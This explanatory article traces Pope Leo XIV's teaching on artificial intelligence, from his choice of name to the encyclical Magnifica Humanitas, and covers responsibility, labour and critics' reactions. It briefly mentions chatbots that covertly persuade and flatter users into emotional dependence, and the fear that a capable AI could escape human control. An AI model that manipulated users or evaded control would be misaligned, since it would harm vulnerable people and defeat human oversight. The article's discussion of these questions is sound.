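# Pope Leo XIV on artificial intelligence, from his choice of name to the encyclical Magnifica Humanitas and after

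## The papal name and the first year of statements on AI

Leo XIV, the head of the Catholic Church since May 2025, has made artificial intelligence (AI) one of the main subjects of his teaching. He raised it within two days of his election, when he explained why he had taken the name Leo. In his first year he wrote about it to company executives, software developers and journalists, and in May 2026 he published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on the human person in the time of AI.

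Popes take a new name when they accept election, often to honour a predecessor. In *Meeting with the College of Cardinals*, his address of 10 May 2025, Leo XIV (2025) said he chose his name mainly because of Leo XIII, pope from 1878 to 1903, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* addressed "the social question" during the first great industrial revolution. He said the Church now offers its social teaching in response to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in AI that pose "new challenges for the defence of human dignity, justice and labour."

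That is the only sentence on AI in the speech. Just before it, he had tied the name to a broader purpose. He felt called to continue on the path of the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of bishops that reformed the Church in the 1960s, as his predecessor Francis had set it out in *Evangelii Gaudium*. He picked out six points from that text, including missionary work, a larger share for bishops and lay people in the Church's life, care for the poor and rejected, and "courageous and trusting dialogue with the contemporary world". Crux (2025), a Catholic news site, described the name as a commitment to the Church's social teaching amid a new revolution in AI. This rightly puts the social teaching first, with AI as the present-day case that seemed to him to call for it.

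### Encyclicals, social doctrine and *Rerum Novarum*

An encyclical is a formal letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church on a matter of faith or morals. Leo XIII addressed his to the bishops; since the 1960s popes have often added "all people of good will". Encyclicals are among the most authoritative documents a pope writes. The Church asks Catholics to give their teaching real assent, though popes do not normally use them to define doctrine infallibly, and a pope's judgement on a practical question, such as how long a miner's shift should be, binds less than the moral principle behind it. Speeches and messages carry less authority, and nearly everything Leo XIV said about AI before May 2026 took those forms.

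Social doctrine is the Church's body of teaching on society, the economy and politics, which historians usually date from *Rerum Novarum*. It rests on a few principles. Human dignity is the worth every person has, regardless of ability or output, because God made human beings in his image. The common good is the set of social conditions that let every person and group flourish. Solidarity is the duty of people and nations to take responsibility for one another, especially the weakest. Subsidiarity means that the smallest community able to make a decision should make it, and larger bodies should support it. The universal destination of goods means that God intended the world's goods for everyone, which limits private ownership.

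In *Rerum Novarum*, published in May 1891, Leo XIII applied several of these ideas to factory work before they had been listed together. He began with the isolation of workers. The old craft guilds had disappeared in the previous century and nothing had replaced them, he wrote, so workers faced their employers alone, and a small number of very rich men had laid on the poor a yoke "little better than that of slavery itself."

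Leo XIII devoted the first part of the letter to refuting the socialist remedy, common ownership. He argued that a worker sells his labour to have something of his own. If the worker lives sparingly and buys land with his savings, the land is his wages in another form, and a state that takes the land takes his wages. Leo also argued that people, unlike animals, which act on instinct in the present, reason about the future and need lasting possessions to provide for it. He granted that God had given the earth to the whole human race and that the state could control the use of property for the public good, but not absorb it altogether. To narrow the gap between rich and poor, he wanted the law to help as many workers as possible become owners.

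Leo XIII was much harder on employers over wages. They argued that a wage is just if both sides freely agree to it. He replied that a worker could accept any wage, or none, if labour were only personal, a use of strength that belongs to him. But labour is also necessary, because the poor have no other way to stay alive, and staying alive is a duty. A wage must therefore be enough to support "a frugal and well-behaved wage-earner", whatever the two sides agreed, and a worker who accepts less out of need or fear suffers an injustice.

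Leo XIII held that the state should intervene when a group suffers harm that nothing else can prevent, and that it owes the poor special care because the rich can protect themselves. He mentioned exhausting hours and dangers to health, and he wanted children kept out of workshops until their bodies and minds had developed. But he thought the law should go no further than the remedy requires. He preferred that associations or boards settle disputes over pay and hours, with the state in reserve, a principle that popes named subsidiarity some forty years later. He considered workers' unions the most important of these associations. He rejected class struggle because he believed that inequality was natural and that capital and labour needed each other, and he wanted governments to prevent strikes by removing their causes.

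### What Leo XIV inherited on AI

The Vatican had been working on AI for some years before Leo's election. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a papal advisory body on medical and bioethical questions, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (Rome Call for AI Ethics, 2022) lists its six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The signatories also asked for AI that does not have as its only goal "greater profit or the gradual replacement of people in the workplace" (Rome Call for AI Ethics, *The call*). The technology site The Next Web pointed out that such values were already common in corporate ethics programmes, including Microsoft's, and reported critics' view that companies adopt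 voluntary codes to avoid regulation. Companies continued to join under the new pope. When the software firm Salesforce signed in October 2025, the academy's president, Renzo Pegoraro, spoke of "translating ethics into practice" (Pontifical Academy for Life, *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, 2025).

Leo's more substantial inheritance was the doctrinal note *Antiqua et Nova*, which the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education published on 28 January 2025 with the approval of Francis, who died that April. Its opening words, which give the note its title, allude to a verse in Matthew's gospel about things new and old. The magazine Commonweal also heard in the title an echo of *Rerum Novarum*, so AI was already being linked to the 1891 encyclical before Leo XIV became pope.

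The note distinguishes two uses of the word "intelligence". In a human being, intelligence belongs to the whole person. It grows through a body and its experiences, through relationships and failures, and it reaches towards truth and goodness. AI research uses the word functionally, so a system counts as intelligent if it produces suitable responses, however it produces them. The note gives the example of the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. It concludes that AI is a product of human intelligence and should not be regarded as an artificial form of it.

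The Vatican concluded from this that only people are moral agents, so identifiable people must be responsible at every stage for what an AI system does. It also insisted that a person's worth comes from being human. If worth depended on what a person could do, then illness, old age or a machine that did the same things better would lower it. The Vatican warned that human labour could lose its economic value, and repeated Francis's call to prohibit weapons that choose and kill their targets without a human decision.

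No advance in AI could refute the distinction as drawn in the note. A footnote adds that even a future general AI that appeared truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature". A philosopher who thinks that a mind simply is what it does will object that this assumes the point in dispute, and the note's support for it comes largely from Thomas Aquinas and the Christian account of body and soul. One passage makes the more cautious claim that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment or authentic relationships.

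### The messages of 2025

Leo XIV signed his first message devoted to AI on 17 June 2025. It was addressed to a conference on AI, ethics and corporate governance, held in Rome on 19 and 20 June. Fortune (2025) reported that Silicon Valley executives and Vatican officials were in the audience, and that the Vatican has no power to regulate the companies concerned.

In *Message of Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Second Annual Conference*, Leo XIV (2025) repeated Francis's description of AI as "above all else a tool". He reasoned that much of a tool's ethical force comes from its users' intentions. Some people had used AI to promote equality, while others might use it for selfish gain or to stir up conflict. He proposed judging uses of AI by whether they serve the development of the whole person, intellectual and spiritual as well as material.

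Leo added his own concern about the effect of AI on children's "intellectual and neurological development", and he warned against mistaking access to data for intelligence, citing *Antiqua et Nova*. He said that no generation had ever had so much information so quickly, but that the young also needed an apprenticeship to older people, through which they could make truth part of their moral lives. He spoke only of "possible consequences" and offered no evidence on how AI affects children's brains. The same week, on 21 June, he touched on the ethics of AI in an address to members of parliaments. *Pope Leo XIV urges Catholic technologists to spread the Gospel with AI* (2025), from the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops, mentions the address.

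The AI for Good summit in Geneva is a yearly meeting of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology. On 10 July it received a text headed "Message of the Holy Father", which Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Secretary of State and the pope's most senior official, signed on Leo's behalf. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who represents the Holy See (the pope's government) at the UN in Geneva, read it out, according to Vatican City State (2025). The message is good evidence of the Holy See's position but weaker evidence of how Leo XIV himself thinks or writes.

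In *Message of the Holy Father*, Parolin (2025) added a call for "coordinated local and global governance of AI", founded on human dignity and basic freedoms, and for regulation based on more than usefulness and efficiency. He wrote that responsibility begins with those who build and manage the systems, and that users share it. He also reminded the summit that about 2.6 billion people still lack access to communication technologies. He did not say which body should govern AI or what rules it should make.

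In the Geneva text, Parolin repeated almost word for word the remark in *Antiqua et Nova* about moral discernment and relationships, but without "currently", writing that AI "cannot replicate" them. Perhaps someone was only shortening the sentence, but the cut turns a cautious observation about the machines of January 2025 into a claim about AI as such.

Leo XIV's next message, signed on 3 November 2025, went to people who were building AI. The Builders AI Forum met at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome on 6 and 7 November to support AI products for the Church's own work, such as teaching tools for Catholic schools. Leo XIV was warmer about AI in *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the Builders AI Forum* (2025) than anywhere else that year. He told the participants that human inventiveness comes from God, so technological innovation can be a way of taking part in "the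 divine act of creation."

"Every design choice expresses a vision of humanity," Leo XIV wrote, and he also asked developers to make moral discernment a regular part of their work. In June he had emphasized the intentions of the people who use AI. Now he emphasized the decisions developers make long before anyone uses it. For instance, a chatbot built to keep lonely people talking raises a moral question even if all its users mean well. The Vatican had already made this point in *Antiqua et Nova*, but it was a change of emphasis in Leo XIV's own messages.

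### Voices and faces

Leo XIV's longest text on AI before the encyclical was his message for World Communications Day, which the Church marks every year with a papal letter on the media. The Vatican's communication department announced his theme, "Preserving human voices and faces", in September 2025. Its *Press Release of the Dicastery for Communication* (2025) states that AI tools cannot replace human capacities for empathy, ethics and moral responsibility. The message followed on 24 January 2026, the feast of the patron saint of journalists, and most dioceses were to celebrate World Communications Day on 17 May, according to the USCCB's *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says* (2026).

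Leo XIV (2026) began *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* with the etymology of "person". The Greek word meant "face", and he derived the Latin word from a verb meaning "to sound through", as a voice does. He argued that people meet one another through face and voice, which for Christians carry the mark of a God who made human beings to speak with him. Systems that simulate faces and voices therefore not only make information less reliable but also enter "the deepest level of communication, that of human relationships." He called the challenge anthropological, meaning that it concerns what human beings are and may become, more than what machines can do.

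Leo XIV argued that social media algorithms reward quick emotion, because it holds users' attention and attention is profitable, and penalise the slower work of understanding. He said chatbots are good at covert persuasion because they imitate feeling and adapt to each user. Since they are always available and "excessively 'affectionate'", they can become "hidden architects of our emotional states". He argued that people who replace friends with a system that catalogues their thoughts end up in a world of mirrors and lose the chance to meet anyone different from themselves. He also objected to systems that present statistical probability as knowledge, and to the use of masterpieces of music, art and literature as mere training material for machines.

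He saw "only a handful of companies" behind all this and spoke of oligopolistic control, meaning control of a market by a few firms. This took him from the ethics of individual users and designers to the question of power. He did not want to stop innovation. He asked platforms to weigh the common good alongside profit, and developers to be open about their design principles and moderation systems. He thought lawmakers could protect people from forming emotional attachments to chatbots. He said media companies should label AI-generated content clearly and protect journalists' authorship. He also asked schools to teach AI literacy at every level, and here he returned to the comparison behind his name. Just as the industrial revolution had required people to learn to read, he argued, the digital revolution requires them to understand how algorithms shape what they see.

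The letter argues persuasively that a flattering machine can deepen loneliness, but it offers little evidence. Leo XIV stated as facts that chatbots are "surprisingly effective" at covert persuasion and that there is "abundant evidence" about engagement algorithms, yet his only footnote cites Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop. This is normal for the genre, though a sceptic would have to look elsewhere for the studies. On the day itself, 17 May 2026, he told the crowd in St Peter's Square that communication in the era of AI must respect "the truth of the human person", as Crux reported.

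### Expectations of an encyclical, and a commission

These four messages contain little about labour, although the papal name could be taken as the promise of a second *Rerum Novarum*. Parolin's text for Geneva lists "work" among the areas that AI is transforming, and the letter of January 2026 defends journalists and artists, but none of the messages mentions wages or unions. They do not discuss AI weapons either, beyond a brief reference to the military and a warning about conflict. Leo XIV wrote mostly about what intelligence is, how children grow up and what happens to friendship.

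By mid-May 2026 journalists knew that an encyclical was coming. The German news agency dpa, in *Vatican gets serious about AI with new commission*, gave its reported working title and expected it by the end of the month. The Associated Press, as quoted in CathNews NZ's *Pope backs creation of Vatican commission on AI*, expected it to call for an ethics-based approach that puts human dignity and peace first. Bishop Antonio Staglianò, president of the Pontifical Academy of Theology, expected something more demanding. He told reporters on 18 May that ethical codes are beautiful, but asked who has abided by them. He wanted a change of heart and a "true great political and social revolution", according to the USCCB's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* (2026). His remark was awkward because another papal academy had sponsored the Rome Call for AI Ethics.

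On 3 May 2026 Leo XIV approved a standing Inter-Dicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence (a dicastery is a department of the Holy See). Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the dicastery for human development, set out its terms in *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (Czerny, 2026), which the Vatican published on 16 May. Seven institutions have seats on the commission. Four are dicasteries: Czerny's own and those responsible for doctrine, for culture and education, and for communication. The other three are papal academies: the Academy for Life, which had sponsored the Rome Call, and two that advise the pope on the natural and the social sciences.

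The head of each member institution appoints one representative. Czerny's department coordinates the group for the first year, which is renewable. The pope then assigns the job to one of the members for a year at a time. The coordinating department helps the members work together and share information about their AI projects, "including policies on its use within the Holy See." Czerny gave the commission no authority over companies or dioceses and no role in issuing doctrine.

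The commission's members first met on 17 June 2026, after the encyclical was published. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026) lists three possible first steps: mapping what Vatican bodies already do on AI, collecting themes from each of them, and developing guidelines for the Holy See's own use of the technology.

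## What the encyclical says AI is and who should control it

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), and published it ten days later. The encyclical has 245 numbered paragraphs (marked ¶ here) and about 42,000 words. The Vatican issued it in eight modern languages, and it was the first encyclical to come out without a Latin version.

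Leo XIV attended the presentation of Magnifica Humanitas himself, though popes usually leave the presentation of an encyclical to cardinals. The speakers beside him were Cardinals Víctor Manuel Fernández and Michael Czerny, the theologians Anna Rowlands and Léocadie Lushombo, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Olah leads Anthropic's research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Fortune (2026) found him a curious choice because he is a billionaire and a self-declared atheist.

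In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under commercial and geopolitical pressure, and under "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". These pressures can conflict with doing the right thing, so he wanted critics who are not subject to them. He asked the Church for help with three questions. The first is how to share the gains from AI beyond the few wealthy countries that develop it, since AI may displace human labour on a very large scale and nobody has a mechanism for sharing them. The second is what a good life for families looks like when AI models are everywhere, which nobody has worked out. The third is what the models are, which nobody quite knows.

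Olah's admission about incentives went against his company's interest, which makes it more believable. But Anthropic builds and sells the kind of system that Leo XIV was criticising, and in 2026 it raised $65 billion from investors at a valuation of $965 billion. Asking for critics is also easier for a company than accepting a regulator. Lushombo's remarks were less comfortable for the industry. She said AI "can very easily be colonial" and expected it to do more to violate the rights of poorer countries, according to the USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026).

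The encyclical's authorship came into dispute after the AI-detection tool Pangram flagged several paragraphs as machine-written. Matteo Wong of The Atlantic doubted that the tool was reliable and pointed to a report that the pope had written the text with pen and paper.

### Babel and Jerusalem

Leo XIV opened the encyclical with two building projects from the Bible. In Genesis, the people of Babel try to build a tower that reaches heaven, to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered. He described their project as "a single language, a single technology, a single direction" (¶7). They end up unable to understand one another. In the second project, Nehemiah, a Jew serving the Persian king, gets permission to return to Jerusalem after the Babylonian exile and rebuild its walls. He inspects the ruins in silence and gives each family a section to repair (¶8).

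Leo XIV made much of his argument about control through the two images. He wrote that states used to steer innovation, but that the main drivers are now private companies, often transnational, with more resources than many governments (¶5). He worried about this concentration of power as well as what the companies might do with it. Babel's builders cooperate well, but their project goes wrong because they have one plan and no room for anyone else's.

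Nehemiah's rebuilding of Jerusalem's wall is an imperfect model for sharing responsibility for AI. Nehemiah had a king's permission, and somebody had to decide which family built which section. Leo XIV gave sections to scientists, entrepreneurs, workers, teachers, legislators and religious communities, but the comparison leaves open who assigns the sections today and what happens when the richest builder ignores the plan.

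Chapter three, which contains most of the teaching on AI, starts from what Pope Francis called the technocratic paradigm, the habit of letting the "logic of efficiency, control and profit alone" decide personal, social and economic questions. A hospital can fall into this habit without any software, for example by judging its nurses only by how many patients they see per hour. AI strengthens the habit because it makes more of life measurable and lets a few people act on the measurements.

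### Grown systems without an inner life

Leo XIV's first claim about the technology itself is that developers "cultivate" AI systems more than they build them, and understand them poorly (¶98). Engineers choose a structure, a training method and data, and training then adjusts an enormous number of internal values until the system performs well. No one writes the rules it ends up following. Olah contrasted this with an aeroplane, which its makers understand because they designed every part. In *Pope Leo’s First AI Encyclical*, a commentary published the same day, John-Clark Levin considered the pope's point the most important fact for the public to understand about AI and praised him for putting it so clearly.

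Leo XIV was much more confident in the next paragraph, where he wrote that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence", though they often surpass people in speed and computing capacity (¶99). He wrote that they have no body or experiences and "do not feel joy or pain". In his view, they have no moral conscience, since they do not judge good and evil or bear responsibility for consequences. They also do not understand what they produce, because they lack the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom. He described their learning as only "statistical adaptation based on data and feedback".

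These two paragraphs are hard to reconcile. If the developers barely know what goes on inside the systems, it is unclear how anyone can be sure that the systems feel nothing. Olah raised this difficulty in the pope's presence. He said his team had found evidence of introspection in AI models, and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease," but that he did not know what this meant. His findings make the claim in ¶99 less obvious but do not refute it, because a state can play the part that fear plays, for instance by making a system avoid something, without the system feeling afraid.

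A defender of Leo XIV can reply that he never claimed to have looked inside AI systems. Like *Antiqua et Nova*, he bases his view on an account of the human person in which body, soul and relationships make understanding possible. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but it will only persuade people who accept the account. The disagreement about whether AI understands is partly about what "understand" means. A programmer may say that a system understands a piece of code if it can predict what the code will do and repair it when it breaks, while Leo XIV meant something that requires having lived. Choosing a definition will not settle the harder question of whether a machine has experiences.

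Levin thought the pope had denied that present AI is conscious but left open whether future models could suffer. The present tense of ¶99 allows this reading, but it is a generous one because *Antiqua et Nova* had denied real intelligence to both present AI and future general AI.

Leo XIV's case for controlling AI does not need all of ¶99, only the claim that a machine cannot take responsibility in a person's place. If a company's model turned out to have feelings, the company would still be responsible for what it built and sold. But it would also have duties to the model, which ¶99 does not allow for.

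### Responsibility, and a refused loan

The chapter then turns to who is responsible for AI. Leo XIV wrote that AI is not morally neutral, because its design embodies choices (¶104). In the introduction, he wrote that AI "takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it". In June 2025 he had placed most of the responsibility on users, but in the encyclical he also held financiers and regulators responsible. He therefore argued that people must be able to trace responsibility at every stage, from design to use (¶105), and that adoption may need to slow down where institutions cannot keep up (¶106).

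Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan to open a bakery. Software compares her with past borrowers, estimates the chance that she will repay, and rejects her application. The clerk tells her that the system made the decision and that he can do nothing.

By the standard of ¶104, people helped make the system's decision. They chose the records it learned from and set the level of risk at which the bank refuses a loan. If loan officers twenty years ago turned away most people from her district, the records contain few successful borrowers from there, and the software may score her lower for living there. This can happen even if no one at the bank today intended it.

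The clerk's answer also fails the test of ¶105. The data supplier, the software developer, the manager who set the threshold and the bank that adopted the product are each responsible for part of the refusal. In practice, the bank would need to keep records of how the system reached its result, give her a reason she can contest, and name an employee who can reverse the decision. If the bank cannot yet do this, ¶106 gives it a reason to wait before using the software.

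A good objection is that human loan officers have prejudices too and rarely explain them honestly, whereas a bank can test software on thousands of past applications and correct it. Leo XIV's standard allows for most of this, since a tested system could meet it if a manager answers for the decisions, and an officer who owes nobody an explanation would not. Nor does the standard entitle the woman to a loan, since a bank may have sound reasons to refuse.

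The rest is a matter of judgement. Perhaps she missed some payments because she was nursing her mother. Software can include a category for that, but according to ¶99 it cannot understand what the episode meant. Czerny said at the presentation that human beings always transcend "their data profiles". A bank that took this seriously would want a person to review unusual cases.

### Who chooses the values

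To AI researchers, alignment means making a system's goals and behavior match human values or its developers' intentions. Leo XIV's most original argument about AI is that alignment is not enough if a few people choose the values (¶107).

Getting AI to do exactly what its makers consider good could worsen the political problem of who decides what is good. If engineers achieved this with a chatbot used by a billion people, its makers would still have to decide how it talks to a teenager who wants to leave home, or which criticisms of a government it treats as reasonable. People disagree about these things, so appealing to "human values" in general cannot settle them, and the company has to choose. The better its engineers do their work, the further its decisions reach, whereas a badly aligned chatbot might be too erratic to push everyone in one direction.

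The encyclical applies subsidiarity to private companies. In the chapter on principles, Leo XIV wrote that the highest level in the digital world is now "major economic and technological actors" instead of the state. He did not want "a handful of actors" to dictate how data and algorithms are governed, and he called for cooperation that would make the various levels of the global community jointly responsible.

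Somebody still has to write the instructions, and a committee of governments might choose worse values than a company that publishes its own for everyone to criticise. Leo XIV cannot believe that wide consultation makes a value right, because he warned elsewhere in the letter that rulers might abolish basic rights with the "apparent consensus" of frightened or manipulated populations. So he wants broad participation and also moral limits that no vote can remove. Many constitutions also combine the two, but they have courts and procedures for doing it, which cooperation among "various levels" does not yet provide.

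Later in the letter, Leo XIV still wants people to instil values in AI systems (¶198). This is compatible with ¶107 if alignment is necessary but insufficient. A system without decent values is dangerous whoever controls it, but instilling those values doesn't prevent the system from giving its owners too much power.

It is less clear how either paragraph fits ¶99, since it seems odd to instil values in something that cannot tell good from evil. The best answer is that the values remain human ones, just as a lift that will not move with its doors open applies its engineer's safety rules without caring about passengers. But engineers know exactly how the lift's safety mechanism works, and according to ¶98 they do not know this about AI. They can train a system towards good behaviour and test it, but they cannot be certain that it will behave the same way in situations they have not tested.

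Many AI safety researchers fear exactly this, that a very capable system could pursue goals nobody chose and escape human control. The danger in ¶107 is nearly the opposite, a system that faithfully serves the goals of a few. Levin found no explicit mention in the encyclical of catastrophic risk or of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that broadly matches or exceeds human abilities, although *Antiqua et Nova* had mentioned both sixteen months earlier. He wanted another encyclical on these questions, preferably before AGI arrives. The omission is surprising because ¶98 leads naturally to the subject.

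### Shared data and "disarmed" AI

Leo XIV also treated data as a shared good (¶108), extending the universal destination of goods to intangible things. His list of goods that should serve all includes "patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data". As with land in *Rerum Novarum*, this limits ownership without abolishing it. For example, a company that trains a diagnostic system on the records of millions of patients could keep a profit but would owe something to the public those records came from.

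An owner gives up less by sharing data than by sharing land, because any number of researchers can use the same records, while two farmers cannot plough the same strip. But data can include private information about patients, and treating it as common property could expose the people it describes unless limits on sharing protect their privacy.

The encyclical's statement that artificial intelligence "needs to be disarmed" (¶110) made the headlines. Leo XIV meant that AI should be freed from military, commercial and geopolitical competition, and from monopoly control. At the presentation he said that AI must turn away from paths leading to "domination, exclusion, and death" and, like nuclear energy, be "at the service of all."

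The nuclear comparison gives some grounds for hope, because rival states did agree to inspections and limits. It is imperfect, though, because reactors and enriched uranium are hard to hide and mostly belong to states, whereas companies develop most AI and anyone with the file can copy a finished model. A company that disarms alone may lose its customers to a competitor, which is the pressure Olah had described, so disarmament in this sense needs agreements that bind everyone at once. Levin took the passage as direct support for international work on AGI safety, but that reads a little too much into a text that, by his own account, never mentions AGI.

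Leo XIV held individual developers responsible even though the incentives are collective. He addressed them directly (¶111) and warned, in Levin's summary, that scientists and company leaders who ignore the wider moral meaning of their work may unintentionally cause grave harm.

### Transhumanism and human limits

Some people who build AI hope it will help people overcome ageing or merge with machines. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human nature, and posthumanism, in one common sense, is the hope that something will replace humanity as we know it. Leo XIV criticised the assumptions behind both (¶115–117). He asked people to accept human weakness rather than treat it as "an error to be corrected." Later in the chapter he offered a Christian version of becoming "more than human" through God's grace, so he did not reject the wish to exceed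 ourselves. He thought transhumanists, like the builders of Babel, looked to fulfil it in the wrong place.

This rests on the Vatican's earlier argument that a person's worth does not depend on ability. A transhumanist can answer that wanting to cure blindness does not mean despising blind people, and the Church agrees, since it runs hospitals. Levin gave the example of cancer, a human weakness that the Church wants researchers to defeat. He asked for guidance on the cases between cancer and intellectual disability, such as medicine that greatly extends life. Doctors need more than a rule against seeing weakness as an error to decide which weaknesses to treat.

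### Too mild, or too trusting

Matthew Walther, a Catholic writer who regards the rise of AI as "unambiguously evil", called the encyclical "disappointingly measured and cautious" in a New York Times article, according to Newser's *Op-Ed* (2026). New Savanna's *Eh?* (2026), a blog post also critical of the text, quotes the article at greater length. Walther argued that advice on the ethical use of AI is useless if the technology itself cheapens human life. He complained that Leo XIV had not discussed how AI helps turn medicine from a humane profession into an algorithmic service, and he compared Olah's presence to Leo XIII inviting the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller to hear him speak on the dignity of labour.

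The comparison with 1891 partly weakens Walther's case. Leo XIII accepted industry and demanded protection for workers, so a successor who accepts AI and demands accountability is following him fairly closely. Walther also doubted that encyclicals could save humane values. He put his hope in a Christian cultural movement centered on the Mass, and in that view a fiercer letter would have achieved little more. But his objection to the premise stands. If some uses of AI degrade people even under the best governance, tracing responsibility will identify who is to blame but won't prevent the harm.

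Compact, an American political magazine, made a related complaint that Leo XIV had accepted technological development as the natural course of events and offered few specifics. The claim about technological development is too strong, because in ¶106 he considers slowing adoption, which would make no sense if the course were fixed. The claim about specifics is fairer, since he called for "adequate regulatory tools" in ¶5, for instance, without describing one.

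Other reactions were warmer. UnHerd (2026) called the encyclical "timely, bold and extremely sensible" and welcomed a view of AI from someone who was not selling it, although the article's headline said the letter fails to tackle the AI threat. The Guardian's editorial, quoted in The Week's *AI*, backed the call for regulation and said secular readers could support the encyclical's "humanity-first message".

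Ned Desmond, a Catholic who lives in Silicon Valley, had a different complaint. In First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*, he praised ¶99 as a basis for pastoral teaching but attacked ¶100, where Leo XIV allowed that a machine's imitation of a caring friend can be pleasant to talk to and "at times genuinely helpful". Desmond thought this amounted to telling Catholics that such chatbots are harmless, when some users had become dependent on them, developed psychosis or died by suicide. He wanted the pope to concentrate on machines that seem conscious and manipulate people better than any human could, and he considered data centres and badly paid data workers side issues.

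"At times genuinely helpful" does not mean harmless. Leo XIV had already warned against emotional attachment to chatbots in January 2026, and the encyclical has a section on digital dependencies. Still, Desmond had noticed a real risk that a lonely reader may remember the permission and forget the warning, especially when the permission comes from a pope. The point about data workers is harder to dismiss, because people who label data for very low pay belong near the centre of a letter that follows *Rerum Novarum*.

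Desmond also found a "blind spot" in the image of Nehemiah. He argued that Leo XIV trusts in patient listening and shared discernment, while Silicon Valley moves far faster than any such process and its companies gain respectability from taking part, as when Olah sat beside the pope. Governments can act before the dialogue finishes, and Leo XIV asked for regulation as well as conversation. But if companies keep releasing new systems during the dialogue, the request in ¶106 to slow down matters more than the invitation to talk, and it is also the request they have the strongest commercial reasons to ignore.

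## What the encyclical says about work and weapons

Leo XIII wrote about factory labour, so the part of *Magnifica Humanitas* on work (¶148–164) is the best place to check how far Leo XIV's comparison with 1891 holds. Leo XIV wrote that work is more than a source of income (¶149) because people also find purpose and fulfilment in it. He concluded that cash support is not an adequate substitute for a job (¶154).

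John Paul II had set out much of the reasoning in his 1981 encyclical, *Laborem Exercens*. He distinguished what work produces from what it does for the worker, and considered the second more important. A carpenter who makes a table also becomes more skilled and earns the trust of the people who order from her. If a machine made the table instead, she would gain nothing except, perhaps, a share of the price.

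Leo XIV argues that replacing lost wages does not replace the other things a job provides. If a translation agency replaces a translator with software and the government sends her old salary every month, she can still pay her rent. But nobody needs the skill she spent ten years acquiring, and she has no colleagues or clients who would notice if she did the work badly.

¶154 is a good argument against treating a payment as the end of society's obligations, but a weak argument against making the payment. Plenty of jobs are dull or degrading, and retired people, parents and volunteers lead full lives without wages. John Paul II counted any human activity, manual or intellectual, as work, so a payment that let the translator look after her father would support work in his sense. Francis suggested in 2020 that it might be time to consider a "universal basic wage" for people in informal jobs.

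The position looks more convincing when you consider power. A worker has some power over an employer who needs her because she can refuse to work, but someone who lives on a government payment has nothing comparable to withhold. The recipient can still vote, but if a few companies produce most of what a country consumes, she depends on those companies continuing to pay taxes and on politicians continuing to collect them.

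### Protecting workers

Leo XIV wanted verifiable protection of jobs, and retraining, whenever automation is introduced (¶156). An insurance company that replaces its claims handlers, for example, can easily promise to retrain them, but to check the promise, an outsider would need to know how many handlers lost their jobs, how many finished a course, and what they were earning a year later.

A union could do this checking, and Leo XIV asked unions to open themselves to new kinds of employment (¶155). Couriers who get their jobs through an app have no shared workplace, and the company often treats them as independent businesses, so they deal with it alone, as the workers in *Rerum Novarum* did with their employers.

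He also addressed taxation and social protection (¶162–164). Many countries fund pensions and health care partly through contributions on wages. If software takes over wage-earners' tasks, profits may rise while contributions fall, just when more people need help. Governments would then have to raise more from profits or capital, which companies can move abroad far more easily than workers can move. A national tax also does little for countries with no AI industry to tax, which was Olah's worry.

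Some of the labour behind AI is hard for its users to see (¶173). Data labellers mark objects in images, rate chatbots' answers and filter out violent material to help train AI systems. Miners dig up the metals used in chips and batteries. A company that sells a chatbot may employ none of these people directly, because it buys through a chain of contractors. Since AI has created these workers' jobs, retraining doesn't help them. They need better pay and safer conditions, as factory workers did in 1891, so the encyclical's older vocabulary about labour suits them well.

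### How far the comparison with 1891 holds

Leo XIV could take much from his predecessor with little change: a few owners control the new machines, individual workers are weak against them, and the state has a duty to protect people who cannot protect themselves.

But Leo XIII rejected class struggle partly because he thought capital and labour needed each other. Factory owners needed workers, so a strike could hurt them. If AI comes to do most work better and more cheaply than people, owners will need workers much less, and strikes by workers they don't need will have no effect. A writer for Catholic Stand, a Catholic website, makes a similar complaint in an essay on the encyclical's "missing theology of labor." The writer praises the letter's account of how AI systems come about, but says that in the chapter on work Leo XIV falls back on fair pay, unemployment and the dignity of the worker,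 "the categories of 1891 and 1981."

The complaint is fair if AI replaces labour altogether, because retraining then fails. A translator who becomes a bookkeeper may find that AI can do that job too. The complaint is less fair if AI mostly changes which jobs people do, because retraining and stronger unions are then sensible policies.

Leo XIII's hope that workers would save and buy property also depended on wages. A modern equivalent would be to give people a direct share in AI companies or their profits. Leo XIV takes a step in that direction when he treats data and algorithms as goods that should serve everyone (¶108), and this idea may turn out to be more useful to workers than the chapter on work.

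The other large difference is geography. A government in 1891 could send an inspector to a factory. Today a company in one country can train a model in another and sell it to an employer in a third, whose workers lose their jobs. The workers' government can regulate the employer but may have little power over the developer.

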